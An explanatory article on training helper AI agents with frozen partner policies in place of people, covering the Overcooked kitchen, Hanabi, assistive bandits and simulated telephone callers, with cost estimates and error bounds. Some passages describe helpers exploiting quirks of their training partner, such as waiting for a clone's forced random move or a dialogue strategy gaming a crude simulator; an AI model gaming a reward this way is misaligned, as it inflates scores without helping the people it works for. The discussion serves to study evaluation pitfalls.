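# Training a helper AI with a frozen partner in place of a person

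## What a frozen partner is

A frozen partner is a program that stands in for a person while a second program, the helper, learns to assist people. The partner does not change during training. Researchers have trained AI cooks, card players and chat assistants this way because the usual learning method needs far more practice than any group of people would be willing to do.

The standard example is a kitchen game introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points together for each bowl of onion soup they serve. A person controls one cook, and an AI controls the other. The AI should make the person's work go faster, for example by fetching a dish when the soup is nearly ready or by stepping back out of a narrow passage. At the start of training, the AI can do neither, and its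 moves are close to random. A trained program therefore controls the person's cook during training, and a person takes over only once the AI has finished learning.

### The basic terms

In each timestep of the game, each cook takes one action, such as a step to the left, and the kitchen updates. An episode is one run from the opening position to the end, often 400 timesteps. The reward is the number of points the team receives during the episode, here 20 for each soup.

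A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One line of a policy might be "Holding an onion, one square below the pot: up with probability 0.9, left with probability 0.1." For most policies, a neural network computes these probabilities instead of a person writing them out, and the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, determine the policy.

Reinforcement learning adjusts those parameters by trial and error, so that actions that tended to bring more reward become more likely. This takes a great many trials. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained their cooks for a billion timesteps in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used three billion per agent in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. The easiest way to supply a teammate for so much training is self-play,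 in which the learning policy practises with a copy of itself.

Behaviour cloning produces a policy without any reward. Researchers record people playing, split the recording into pairs of situation and action, and train a network to predict which action the person took. The network imitates those people, so it may play badly if they did.

J(h, p) is the average total reward per episode when helper policy h cooks with partner policy p. The best response to p is the h that maximizes J(h, p). A partner pool is a set of partners from which the training program draws one for each episode. The best response to a pool is the h that maximizes the average of J(h, p) over the pool.

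Those two best responses can differ. Suppose one helper earns 200 points with a partner who only carries onions and 40 with a partner who only serves, while another helper earns 140 with each. The second helper is the better response to the pair because it averages 140 points against the first helper's 120, but it earns 60 fewer points with the onion carrier. *ConventionPlay* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to having to adapt to the partner during play, which a specialist doesn't need to do.

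### What stays fixed, and what does not

A frozen partner's parameters stay fixed, but it still acts at every timestep and reacts to what it encounters. For example, a cloned cook that finds the helper in its path will walk around it if the recorded people usually did the same.

A frozen partner that remembers the episode can adapt during it. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They point out that behaviour can change even when parameters are fixed. Their stand-ins take the history of the game as input, so an unexpected hint from a teammate can change how they play for the rest of the game. But their rule for choosing moves stays the same, however many games the helper plays.

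In self-play, by contrast, the partner changes whenever the helper does, because the two are the same network. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two agents that meet head-on. They can pass if A goes left and B goes right, or the reverse, which works equally well. A self-play agent needs to learn only one of these solutions, so it can become very skilled without ever meeting a partner that goes to the other side.

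Training several different policies together helps less than one might expect. Strouse and colleagues tested this with 32 agents that learned at the same time in random pairings, and they note that a shared reward encourages such agents to play alike. Policies that adapt to each other reach a convention that a newcomer does not share, which *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) calls a "secret handshake". A frozen partner cannot adapt to the helper, so the helper has to do all the adapting. In this respect, training is harsher than real life, because people adapt to their teammates too.

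Training with live people is possible when the task is small. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) mounted a tray with a ball and a simple maze on a robot arm. The person tilted the tray along one axis and the learning agent tilted it along the other, so neither could bring the ball to the goal alone. An agent with no earlier training learned to play usefully within 30 minutes.

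In Shafti and colleagues' main experiment, seven people each played 80 trials of at most 40 seconds with an agent that updated after every trial. This gave each agent at most 16,000 decisions to learn from, compared with the billion timesteps of the kitchen runs, though the agents had already trained with an expert for about 15 minutes. Afterwards each person played with their own agent and with agents that other people had trained. Three players did consistently well with their own agent and unevenly with one of the other agents, while three others did better with that same agent than with their own. Shafti and colleagues take this as a sign that person and agent had learned together and that personal models matter. The sample is small, but the result fits the worry about conventions, which is that an agent trained with one partner can end up suited to that partner.

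### Where frozen partners come from

The partners in the literature come from four main sources.

- **Scripts.** A programmer writes the partner's rules as code, or a language model does, as in the Python partners of Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The partner learned the game earlier, usually in self-play, and its training stopped before the helper's began.
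- **Human recordings.** Behaviour cloning turns recorded play into a partner, the method Carroll and colleagues used in the first experiment with the kitchen game.
- **Language models.** A prompt or some extra training makes the model act as the person; one that writes the user's side of a conversation is a user simulator.

The categories overlap. Simmons and colleagues, for instance, trained their partners by reinforcement learning but gave them human limits: a reaction delay of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds and an inability to notice small changes in speed and tilt. Partners also differ a good deal in how much compute they need. Teiletche and colleagues chose code partly because it takes little compute to run, whereas a language model that picks each move itself needs a compute-heavy call at every step.

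### The Overcooked kitchen

The kitchen game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game from 2016, and has become the field's common test. Zhang and colleagues report that over 700 papers use it to study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner one has never met.

The kitchen is a grid. A cook has six actions: up, down, left, right, stay still, and "interact", whose effect depends on the square in front. Interacting takes an onion or a dish from a dispenser, or puts a held onion in a pot or on a counter. Three onions in a pot start the soup, which cooks for 20 timesteps. A cook must then bring a dish, take the soup out of the pot and carry it to the serving area, where it earns the 20 points. Each cook and each counter square holds one item at a time. The instructions for human players in *CooT* (2025) include a reminder that two cooks cannot stand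 on the same square, and this rule causes much of the difficulty.

One soup therefore takes nine "interact" actions (six for the onions, then dish, soup and delivery) with walking in between, and the points arrive only after the ninth. A beginner moving almost at random would hardly ever earn them, so Carroll and colleagues gave their agents small bonuses for steps along the way, such as putting an onion in a pot, and reduced the bonuses to zero over the course of training.

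They also designed the five layouts that most later work still uses. The descriptions here combine theirs with those of Strouse and colleagues and those in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).

| Layout | The kitchen | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room with a single pot | Moving about without blocking the other cook |
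| Asymmetric Advantages | A room for each cook, one with onions close to the pots, the other with the serving area close by | Dividing the work according to who is better placed |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow ring-shaped passage | Settling on a direction, clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | Two separate halves, with onions and dishes on one side and pots and serving area on the other | Passing things over the counter, since neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
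| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central counter | Discovering that handing onions across the counter beats carrying them round |

A strong helper can make up for a weak partner by doing everything itself in Counter Circuit, but not in Forced Coordination. In Counter Circuit, one cook can make soup alone by walking the whole loop, though more slowly, so a pair can get a decent score with very little cooperation.

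Both players can see the whole kitchen. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts this as an advantage, because any trouble in coordinating must then come from the partner's behaviour rather than from missing information. Full visibility also makes the kitchen an easier setting than most of those where people want help.

Details of the game vary between studies. Strouse and colleagues used tomatoes instead of onions, and according to PyPI's *Cooperative multi-agent environment based on Overcooked*, the current software allows up to three ingredients per soup. Raw scores cannot be compared across papers because the units and game lengths differ. Carroll and colleagues reported points over 400 timesteps. Strouse and colleagues counted soups, over 540 timesteps with artificial partners and 300 with people. In the human trials of Zhang and colleagues,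 a game lasted 200 timesteps.

### Training the helper and scoring it

A program that stands in for a person can train the helper or score it afterwards. To score it, researchers commonly use a human proxy, a cloned policy that they keep out of the helper's training. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of people for each layout, split them randomly into two groups and cloned one policy from each. The first policy served as the training partner and the second as the proxy. Strouse and colleagues split their recordings in half in the same way.

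The separation matters because reinforcement learning exploits anything that raises the reward, including habits of the partner that no person has. The clones of Carroll and colleagues sometimes got stuck repeating one action, so the researchers made them move randomly after three timesteps in the same position. A helper could learn to stand still and wait for that move. If the final evaluation used the same clone, it would count this trick as teamwork.

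Carroll and colleagues trained one helper with the proxy itself to see how high a score was possible. They called this helper the "gold standard", and the gap between its score and the ordinary helper's shows how much errors in the training clone lowered the score.

The Hanabi study reports scores that allow a similar comparison, in a game with a maximum of 25 points. A helper trained with a clone of the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released averaged 19.41 with their proxies. The average rose to 22.59 when the clone was instead built from the full collection of 101,096 games, which was also used to build the proxies. The proxies average 22.76 when each plays with its own copy, so the second helper had almost no room left to improve. Part of the rise surely came from the larger sample, which gives a better model of how people play. Part may have come from training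 with a clone built from the same games as the proxies used in the test, and the two effects can't be separated from the score alone. To limit the second effect, Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server and allow each registered entrant a single run of 1,000 games.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) left helpers trained against a human clone out of the automatic scoring because they judged that such helpers can easily exploit a proxy-based score. They relied on games with 80 recruited players.

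Even a properly separate proxy is similar to the training partner, because the same method produced both from the same group of players. In the kitchen experiment, both also included the rule about random moves. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that their training clone was probably closer to the proxy than to a real human. Teiletche and colleagues avoided this similarity by using a language model to write the training partners and scoring helpers with scripts specified in advance without one. Such a test measures how a helper copes with unfamiliar partners, but only a test with people can show whether those partners resemble people. Zhang and colleagues reported separate results for cloned proxies and for 73 human players, and Simmons and colleagues have designed a study to check whether helpers rank in the same order with artificial partners as with human players.

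## What freezing the partner saves, and what it assumes

Using a frozen partner saves a great deal of human time. Published figures for how long helpers train, how fast people play and what players earn give a rough estimate of the savings.

### Hours and money

In the 2019 kitchen experiment, Carroll and colleagues started most helpers in self-play and moved them gradually to the cloned partner. They completed the change after 3 to 7 million timesteps, depending on the layout, so 5 million is a fair round figure for one run. Strouse and colleagues had people play at 300 timesteps a minute, in sessions of 20 one-minute games, and Zhang and colleagues paid their players an average of $19.46 an hour. At that pace and wage, playing 5 million timesteps with a person would take 278 hours, or 833 sessions, and cost about $5,400.

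The longer runs of later studies would be infeasible with a human partner. The table applies the same pace and wage to those runs and, for comparison, includes the speed Zhang and colleagues report for their simulator, around 30,000 timesteps a second on one graphics processor.

| Training run | Timesteps | Hours of human play | Wages | Time in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure for 2019 | 5 million | 278 | $5,400 | Under 3 minutes |
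| Strouse and colleagues, one agent | 1 billion | 55,600 | $1.1 million | 9 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues, one agent | 3 billion | 166,700 | $3.2 million | 28 hours |

These wages are a minimum. Sessions run by Strouse and colleagues averaged 31 minutes because people also had to read instructions and answer questions, and each player earned $10.74 including a bonus. At that rate, 833 sessions would cost nearly $9,000. The money also pays for only one helper in one kitchen. Carroll and colleagues trained with five random seeds (different random starting points) in each of five layouts, and 25 runs at $5,400 each would cost $135,000.

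The players would also have to play at the same time. Carroll and colleagues ran 30 kitchens at once and collected 12,000 timesteps before each network update. With people, 30 players would each finish an 80-second game and then wait for the update, more than 400 times.

Recording people costs far less than paying them to play throughout a helper's training. Carroll and colleagues collected about 18,000 timesteps of paired play per layout. At the same pace, that is one hour of play, or two hours of wages because two people are playing. The clones made from these recordings played about as well as an average person in three of the five layouts and worse in the other two. Any number of helpers can then practise with the same clone.

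A frozen partner has advantages besides lower cost. A program doesn't get tired or bored, so the last game of a long run is as useful as the first. Researchers can repeat a run exactly, or change one detail of the helper and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with a live player. In robotics, a helper that still moves almost at random can make its early mistakes in a simulator, where it can't hit anyone.

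Simulation also gives the training program access to the partner's goal. A real person may want something that no sensor measures, but researchers choose the simulated person's goal, so they can score every action of the helper against it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) trained a robot this way for a task in which it never receives the reward signal. The training program used the simulated rewards to improve the robot's policy.

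Someone still has to build the frozen partner, either from recordings or with more computing. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 partners for a billion timesteps each before their helper's first game, and a training run took three to eight days. A helper meant for people also has to be tested with people at the end. Strouse and colleagues' final test involved 114 players, whose pay comes to about $1,200. That is much less than training with people would cost, but too much to spend on every version of a helper, so they used artificial partners to decide which agents to test with people.

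### A single-agent problem

Freezing the partner also makes the learning problem simpler in a precise sense. Let s be the current situation, a the helper's action and b the partner's action. T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that these lead to situation s′ in the next timestep. If the partner follows a fixed policy p, one can average over everything it might do:

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b p(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

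Σ_b means a sum over all the partner's possible actions, so the new function T′ no longer depends on b. If the partner is standing in a doorway and moves aside with probability 0.9, a helper that steps forward gets through nine times out of ten, just as if it were alone with a door that sometimes jams. The reward is averaged in the same way.

Freezing the partner leaves a Markov decision process, the standard problem of reinforcement learning, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current situation and the agent's action. Any single-agent algorithm can work on it. In self-play, p changes with every update, so T′ changes too, and an action that was good earlier in training may now be bad.

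Carroll and colleagues used this reduction directly by placing the clone inside the game program and treating its choices as "part of the dynamics". *AvE* (2020), a method that rewards a robot for increasing a person's ability to affect their surroundings, also treats the person's changes as part of the environment's dynamics, but it does so because the robot does not know the person's policy.

The formula requires p to depend only on the situation the helper can see. A partner with a memory, like the Hanabi stand-ins that react to the game's history, violates this condition unless the helper tracks the same history. A pool of partners also violates it, because the helper isn't told which partner it has drawn. In these cases the problem is partially observable, which means that some facts affecting what happens next are hidden and the helper has to infer them from what it has seen so far.

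Freezing the partner also leaves a single-agent problem when the goal is hidden from the helper. In an assistance game, a person and a helper share a reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues that finding the best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent partially observable Markov decision process.

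Such a helper infers what its partner wants from what the partner does. In an invented example, the partner is equally likely to want onion soup or tomato soup. It goes to the onions first in 80% of the games where it wants onion soup and in 30% of the games where it wants tomato soup, perhaps because the onions are close by. If the helper sees the partner go to the onions first, the probability that it wants onion soup rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73.

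The helper relies on the partner's policy both to predict what the partner will do and to infer its goal. Real people might go to the onions first in 60% of games regardless of their goal, because the onions are nearer. Going there first would then be no evidence of their goal, and a helper trained with the frozen partner would be too confident about what that goal is.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed human policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. It also gives conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the policy error. In its experiments, more accurate human models repeatedly led to more accurate rewards, so the worst case seems to be unusual.

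A single-agent problem can still be very hard. The Minecraft helper of Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, has to work out which of more than 10^400 possible structures a person is building. But problems in which both sides keep learning are harder to analyse, and guarantees for them are recent. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over n rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly like n^(3/4) and so becomes negligible per round. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable. The helper can use many standard learning algorithms, but the person has to follow an algorithm designed for the purpose, which no ordinary user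 does.

### When the partner differs from people

The best response to a frozen partner may not be a good response to a person. Suppose the two players from the earlier head-on example are now cooks in a corridor. They earn 1 point if both step to their own right or both step to their own left, and nothing if they collide. The frozen partner steps right 90% of the time, while people step right 50% of the time. The helper can also wait to see which way the other cook goes, which always works but takes time, so it earns 0.8 points.

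| Helper's policy | Average with the frozen partner | Average with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Always go left | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wait and react | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Reinforcement learning will settle on "always go right", because it scores 0.9 in training and the alternative scores 0.8. With people, it scores 0.3 less than the alternative. Researchers call this overfitting. The helper has adapted to a habit of its training partner that the people it will work with do not share. More training won't help, because the helper has already found the best response to that partner. The training score won't show the problem either, since the helper that does worse with people scores higher in training.

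The frozen partner can be a poor copy of people and still produce the right helper, as long as its errors don't change which policy is best. Waiting becomes the better policy once the partner steps right less than 80% of the time, so a partner that stepped right 75% of the time would still train the helper to wait, even though it would not match people closely.

A cloned partner can match the correct average of 50% and still miss people's individual habits. Each person might pick a side at random every time, or half of all people might always go right and the other half always go left. A single cloned policy that looks only at the current situation would step right half the time in either case. But if people have fixed habits, a helper can wait once, remember the side and pass at full speed afterwards, which would earn it 9.8 points over ten meetings instead of 8. It can learn to do this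 only if its training partners also have fixed habits, which is one reason to train with a pool of different partners instead of one average partner.

### How large can the loss be?

A short proof puts an upper limit on how much a helper's score can change when a person replaces the frozen partner. The proof measures the difference between two policies by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's probability. In the corridor, the probabilities of going right and left each differ by 0.4, so the total variation is 0.4.

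Let p be the frozen partner's policy and q the person's, and suppose the total variation distance between them is at most ε in every situation. An episode lasts n timesteps, each with a reward between 0 and R. We run two games side by side, one with p and one with q, using the same helper and the same random draws.

1. While the two games are in the same situation, one can draw the two partners' actions together so that they differ with probability at most ε.
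2. The probability that the games have separated by timestep t is therefore at most tε.
3. The reward at timestep t can differ only if they have separated, and then by at most R. The expected difference at that timestep is at most tεR.
4. Adding this up for t = 1, 2, …, n gives εR(1 + 2 + … + n), which equals εRn(n + 1)/2.

The corridor game lasts one timestep, so the bound is 0.4. "Always go right" loses exactly that much when it is paired with people instead of the partner, so the bound can't be any tighter for a single decision.

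The bound is much less useful for a long game. In a kitchen episode of 400 timesteps, with a partner whose action probabilities are off by only 0.01, the bound is 802R. The total reward for the episode is at most 400R, so the bound does not rule out the helper losing all of it. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the maximum, ε would have to be about 0.0005, or one differing action in 2,000.

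A more careful count gives a similar result. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the loss grows with the square of the episode's length using an imitator that makes its first mistake at timestep t, with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and earns nothing from then on. With the numbers above, its expected loss is 303R, still three quarters of the maximum. Because soups are rare, it may make more sense to cap the total reward of the episode than the reward per timestep. The proof then allows a loss of 98% of the cap, because there is a 98% chance that the two games separate at some point.

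If helpers' scores change little when the person replaces the frozen partner, the best response to the partner is also nearly the best helper for the person. Let D be the limit on the change, h the best response to the partner, and k the best helper for the person. With the person, h scores at most D lower than it does with the partner, and k scores at most D higher. Since h scores at least as well as k with the partner, it falls short of k by at most 2D with the person. In the corridor, this limit is 0.8 and the actual shortfall is 0.3.

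All these calculations are pessimistic because they treat the first difference as a disaster. In most kitchens, a cook who steps the wrong way loses only a timestep or two and can turn round. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a theory that takes this into account gives better results. It examines how a cloned policy's accuracy depends on the length of the task when training uses a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability the clone gave to the recorded action. Carroll and colleagues trained their clones with the same penalty.

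Foster and colleagues find that the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task, instead of its square, if the recorded expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert sometimes varies, as people do, growth with the square is unavoidable in the worst case, but the loss can still grow in proportion to the length if mistakes are easy to correct. These results assume that the network can represent the expert's true policy, which is hard to check when the expert is a person.

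For helpers, a more important assumption of the bound above is that p and q are close in every situation. Cloning only brings them close in the situations that occur in the recordings. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives a version that needs closeness only on average over the situations the expert meets, which can be tested. This bound still grows with the square of the length. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) reaches a similar bound and describes how errors compound. A small error leads to a situation missing from the recordings, where the clone makes a larger error that takes it even further from them.

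These theorems, however, concern an imitator that takes the expert's place in an otherwise unchanged environment. A frozen partner's environment does change, because the recorded person had a human teammate and the clone has an AI. The helper may stand where no human teammate stood, or offer dishes at moments when no human did. A clone could match the recordings perfectly and still behave nothing like a person in those situations. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people playing with the current helper from time to time and retraining the clone on the new data, which would require some of the human hours that freezing had saved.

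Theory alone therefore cannot show that a frozen partner will work in a task as long as a kitchen game. It doesn't show that such partners fail either, since it gives only an upper limit on the loss, not a prediction of it.

### A person who is still learning

The calculations so far assume that the person's policy stays the same. Carroll and colleagues also made this assumption, and noted that real players learn and adapt during the game. A frozen partner that is accurate at first can therefore become inaccurate as the person changes. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) shows this in a mathematical model in which a person weights each feature of a decision and corrects the weights with experience. Even if an algorithm's estimate of those weights is exactly right at first, it becomes wrong as the person corrects them.

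Chan and colleagues studied how this affects a helper. They used a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. The player chooses among several arms, each with its own unknown probability of paying out, and tries to win as often as possible. Their experiments used four arms and 50 rounds. Each win was worth 1, and each arm's probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

In the assistive version, the person doesn't pull the arms. Each round has three steps:

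1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm it was and whether it paid. The robot never sees the payment.

The robot has to infer from the person's suggestions which arm is good, while the person is still finding out. Lawrence Chan's *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* compares the person to someone who has to try durian or coriander before knowing whether they like it. Chan explains that the robot needs a belief about the person's belief about the rewards, which was too much for the exact methods of the time. The team therefore simulated the person with a fixed program and trained the robot, a neural network with a memory, on that simulation. Each robot trained for 100 updates, with 5,000 simulated episodes per update, or 25 million rounds in all.

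If the person already knows the arms and only makes occasional mistakes, the robot can help simply by pulling whichever arm the person has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that with this strategy, the robot's expected total loss compared with always pulling the best arm stays finite, however long the game lasts.

The same robot can fail badly with a learner. For example, one arm may be known to give a reward half the time, while another, which the person has yet to try, gives one 70% of the time. If the first pull of the better arm gives nothing, a person who always goes by the average so far will suggest the other arm from then on. The robot counts these suggestions as evidence and pulls the worse arm too, so the person never gets the second try that could correct the mistake. The pair then loses an average of 0.2 per round for ever.

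A robot's help can even be worse than no help. A person who occasionally tries an arm at random will eventually try the better arm again. But a robot that assumes the person is an expert will treat these random tries as mistakes and overrule them, which removes the exploration the person needed.

Chan and colleagues also measured how much the wrong assumption misleads a program that estimates the arms' probabilities from five suggestions. When the program assumed an informed person but the person was still learning, its estimate was worse than if it had assumed the right learning rule. This was true for all five learning rules they tried. For three of them, the estimate was worse than it had been before the first suggestion.

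The main experiment used six simulated people:

- The mostly greedy learner suggests the arm with the best average so far, and a random one 10% of the time.
- Win-stay, lose-shift means repeating the last arm if it paid and switching at random if it didn't.
- Thompson sampling chooses each arm as often as it is likely to be the best, given the evidence.
- Upper credible limit favours arms that might turn out to be good, with some randomness. Psychologists use it as a model of how people behave in such games.
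- The Gittins index is the mathematically optimal strategy for a closely related problem without a final round.
- The informed person knows the probabilities and slips 10% of the time.

They trained one robot with each person and then tested every robot with every person. The table gives the change in wins over 50 rounds, compared with the person playing alone. Each column is a robot, named after the person it trained with.

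| Actual person | Mostly greedy | Win-stay, lose-shift | Thompson | Upper credible limit | Gittins | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
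| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Informed | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

The last column shows the effect of ignoring learning. The robot trained for an informed person made four of the five learners worse off, and the mostly greedy one had about four fewer wins. Only the upper-credible-limit learner did better, gaining 1.28.

Modelling the person as a learner does not guarantee that the robot will help, either. There are 20 ways to pair one of the five learners with a robot trained with a different one, and in 11 of them the person would have done better alone. But the robot trained with the mostly greedy learner helped all four imperfect learners and harmed only the Gittins player, who was already so good that every robot did harm. The Gittins player was the most skilled partner but the worst to train with, producing a robot that harmed everyone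 except the upper-credible-limit learner.

Win-stay, lose-shift also shows that a poor player can be a useful teammate. Alone, it does badly because it leaves good arms after a single loss. But a person using it suggests the same arm after a win and a different one after a loss, so the robot can play as if it saw the rewards. With the robot's help, this strategy fell 3.5 wins short of always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. Across twelve variants of the simulated people, those whose early suggestions carried more information about the best arm tended to have a smaller shortfall with help (a correlation of −0.82).

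In a variant of the game, the robot decided each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. Robots that had trained with a learner first tried the arms evenly so that the person could see the rewards from each, then let the person pull to see which arm they preferred, and finally pulled that arm themselves. Robots trained for an informed person skipped the first step, since their partner already knew the rewards.

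Each simulated learner is still a frozen partner, because the rule behind its suggestions never changes. A frozen partner can therefore represent a person who learns, if the designer has chosen the right learning rule. Chan and colleagues did not test real people, and they suggest the strategies that people actually use as a subject for further research. Their game also has no kitchen to move through and no lasting consequences beyond what the person learns, so the gains and losses may differ in size on richer tasks.

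## Scripted users and simulated patients, 1997 to 2020

Researchers were training helpers with simulated people two decades before the kitchen experiments. The helpers were computer systems that took flight bookings by voice, and the simulated people were telephone callers. A program called the dialogue manager chooses what the system does next, such as asking for the destination, asking for several details at once, or checking the speech recogniser's output with the caller. Engineers call the rule it follows a dialogue strategy, which means the same as a policy.

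Wieland Eckert, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed a statistical model of a caller in 1997 to evaluate dialogue systems. In *Using Markov decision process for learning dialogue strategies* (1998), they treated the conversation as a Markov decision process so that they could use reinforcement learning to search for a good strategy. They combined the two ideas in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000). They estimated a model of the user from data, then used simulated conversations with that model to learn a strategy for an air travel task. The learned strategy was close to a fairly complex one that several research groups had designed by hand.

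Recordings of real calls were too few to learn from directly, as Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management Strategies*. A collection typically held about a thousand conversations, while even a trivial task could have more than 100,000 combinations of situation and action. A program that learns from a fixed collection also can't try anything that the recorded systems never did. A simulated caller will answer any question, in any order, as many times as training requires.

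The simulated caller has to respond as a person would in conversations that nobody recorded. Schatzmann and colleagues add that simulated callers should vary as much as real ones, but each should stay consistent within a conversation. The corridor example showed why consistent habits matter.

### Testing a strategy on a different caller

The same four researchers had already measured how much the choice of simulated caller matters. At the time, most groups tested a learned strategy on the simulated caller that had trained it. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) compared this to testing on the training data in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They built three callers from the same 697 recorded conversations, in which 97 people had used four hand-designed booking systems:

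- The Bigram caller looks only at the system's last action and gives each possible reply as often as people did in the recordings.
- The Levin caller allows only certain pairings of question and reply. Asked for the date, it gives the date with some probability and may volunteer further details.
- The Pietquin caller extends the Levin caller with a goal, so that its answers fit together, and with simple versions of memory and satisfaction.

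All three were frozen partners trained on the recordings with a simple kind of behaviour cloning. They exchanged labels instead of words, so "I want to go to London" became a label showing that the caller had provided a destination, London.

The strategy had to obtain four details: origin, destination, date and time. Each could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3^4 = 81 situations. The system had 256 possible actions. During training it lost 1 point for every action and gained 20 for completing the booking. For the evaluation, Schatzmann and colleagues gave 25 points for each detail obtained and another 25 for each detail confirmed, and again subtracted 1 per action, so a perfect score was just under 200.

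The Bigram strategy averaged 129.9 points with the caller it was trained with. The best hand-designed system had scored 108.2 in the recordings, so by the usual test the learned strategy was 20% better. With the Pietquin caller, it scored only 62.9. The strategies trained with the Levin and Pietquin callers did about as well with the Bigram caller as the Bigram strategy did, so testing with that caller, the crudest model, could not distinguish the good strategies from the bad one.

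The Bigram strategy failed because of how it confirmed details. A system can confirm a detail explicitly ("Your destination is New York, is that correct?") or implicitly, by mentioning it in the next question ("And on what date do you want to go to New York?"). People reply to an implicit confirmation because it contains a question. The Bigram caller captured only the tendency for a reply to follow, so the strategy learned to mention New York without asking anything, and the Bigram caller replied anyway. The Pietquin caller seldom replied, especially if New York was right, and the strategy lost a point for every turn it waited.

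All three strategies shared another fault, which swapping the simulated callers could not reveal. They each opened by asking for all four details at once. On average they requested more than 90% of the details still missing, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-designed systems. If a caller answers everything, asking for four details together and then confirming them together takes two turns, while handling them one at a time takes eight. None of the three caller models could represent a person who loses track of a long question. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to be harder to understand when answering so much at once, and more likely to hang up.

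Testing a helper with a simulated person it hasn't encountered before can reveal that it exploits the peculiarities of one partner, but not that it exploits a mistake common to all the partners. Researchers now also test language-model assistants this way.

Schatzmann and colleagues looked at whether recorded conversations went better when the system happened to act more like a learned strategy. They did not test the strategies on live callers. The correlations were weak, at 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for Bigram, and the Bigram correlation was not statistically significant. The order agrees with the other results. But the recorded systems asked far fewer questions at a time than the learned strategies did, so the recordings contain little evidence about how people would have responded to those strategies.

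### Helpers that learned alongside their partner

People who use a booking system for a while adjust what they say to it, which the frozen callers could not do. One alternative is to train the partner alongside the helper, so that each can adjust to the other.

In *Training an Interactive Helper*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained a helper and its partner by reinforcement learning on the same reward. The two agents stood in a row of five squares while objects of two kinds appeared at the ends. Collecting one kind earned a point and collecting the other lost one, but only the partner could see which was which. The partner also lost 0.1 points whenever it moved, so it was better for the helper to do the moving.

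The helper and its partner developed a simple code. If the first object was good, the partner collected it. If it was bad, the partner stood still, and the helper treated the other kind as good. From then on the helper collected nearly everything. An agent trained to work alone scored 5.99 points per episode and moved about 29 times. The pair scored 9.29 out of a possible 10 or so, and the partner moved only about four times.

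In a second paper from the same year, *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) describe a helper and a partner that exchanged something like a question and an answer. Each agent could see only one square in every direction. In half of the episodes the helper already knew which objects to collect, so the partner had no reason to signal every time. A helper that didn't know moved to where the partner could see it. The partner then took one step towards the object if it was worth collecting, and stayed put if it wasn't.

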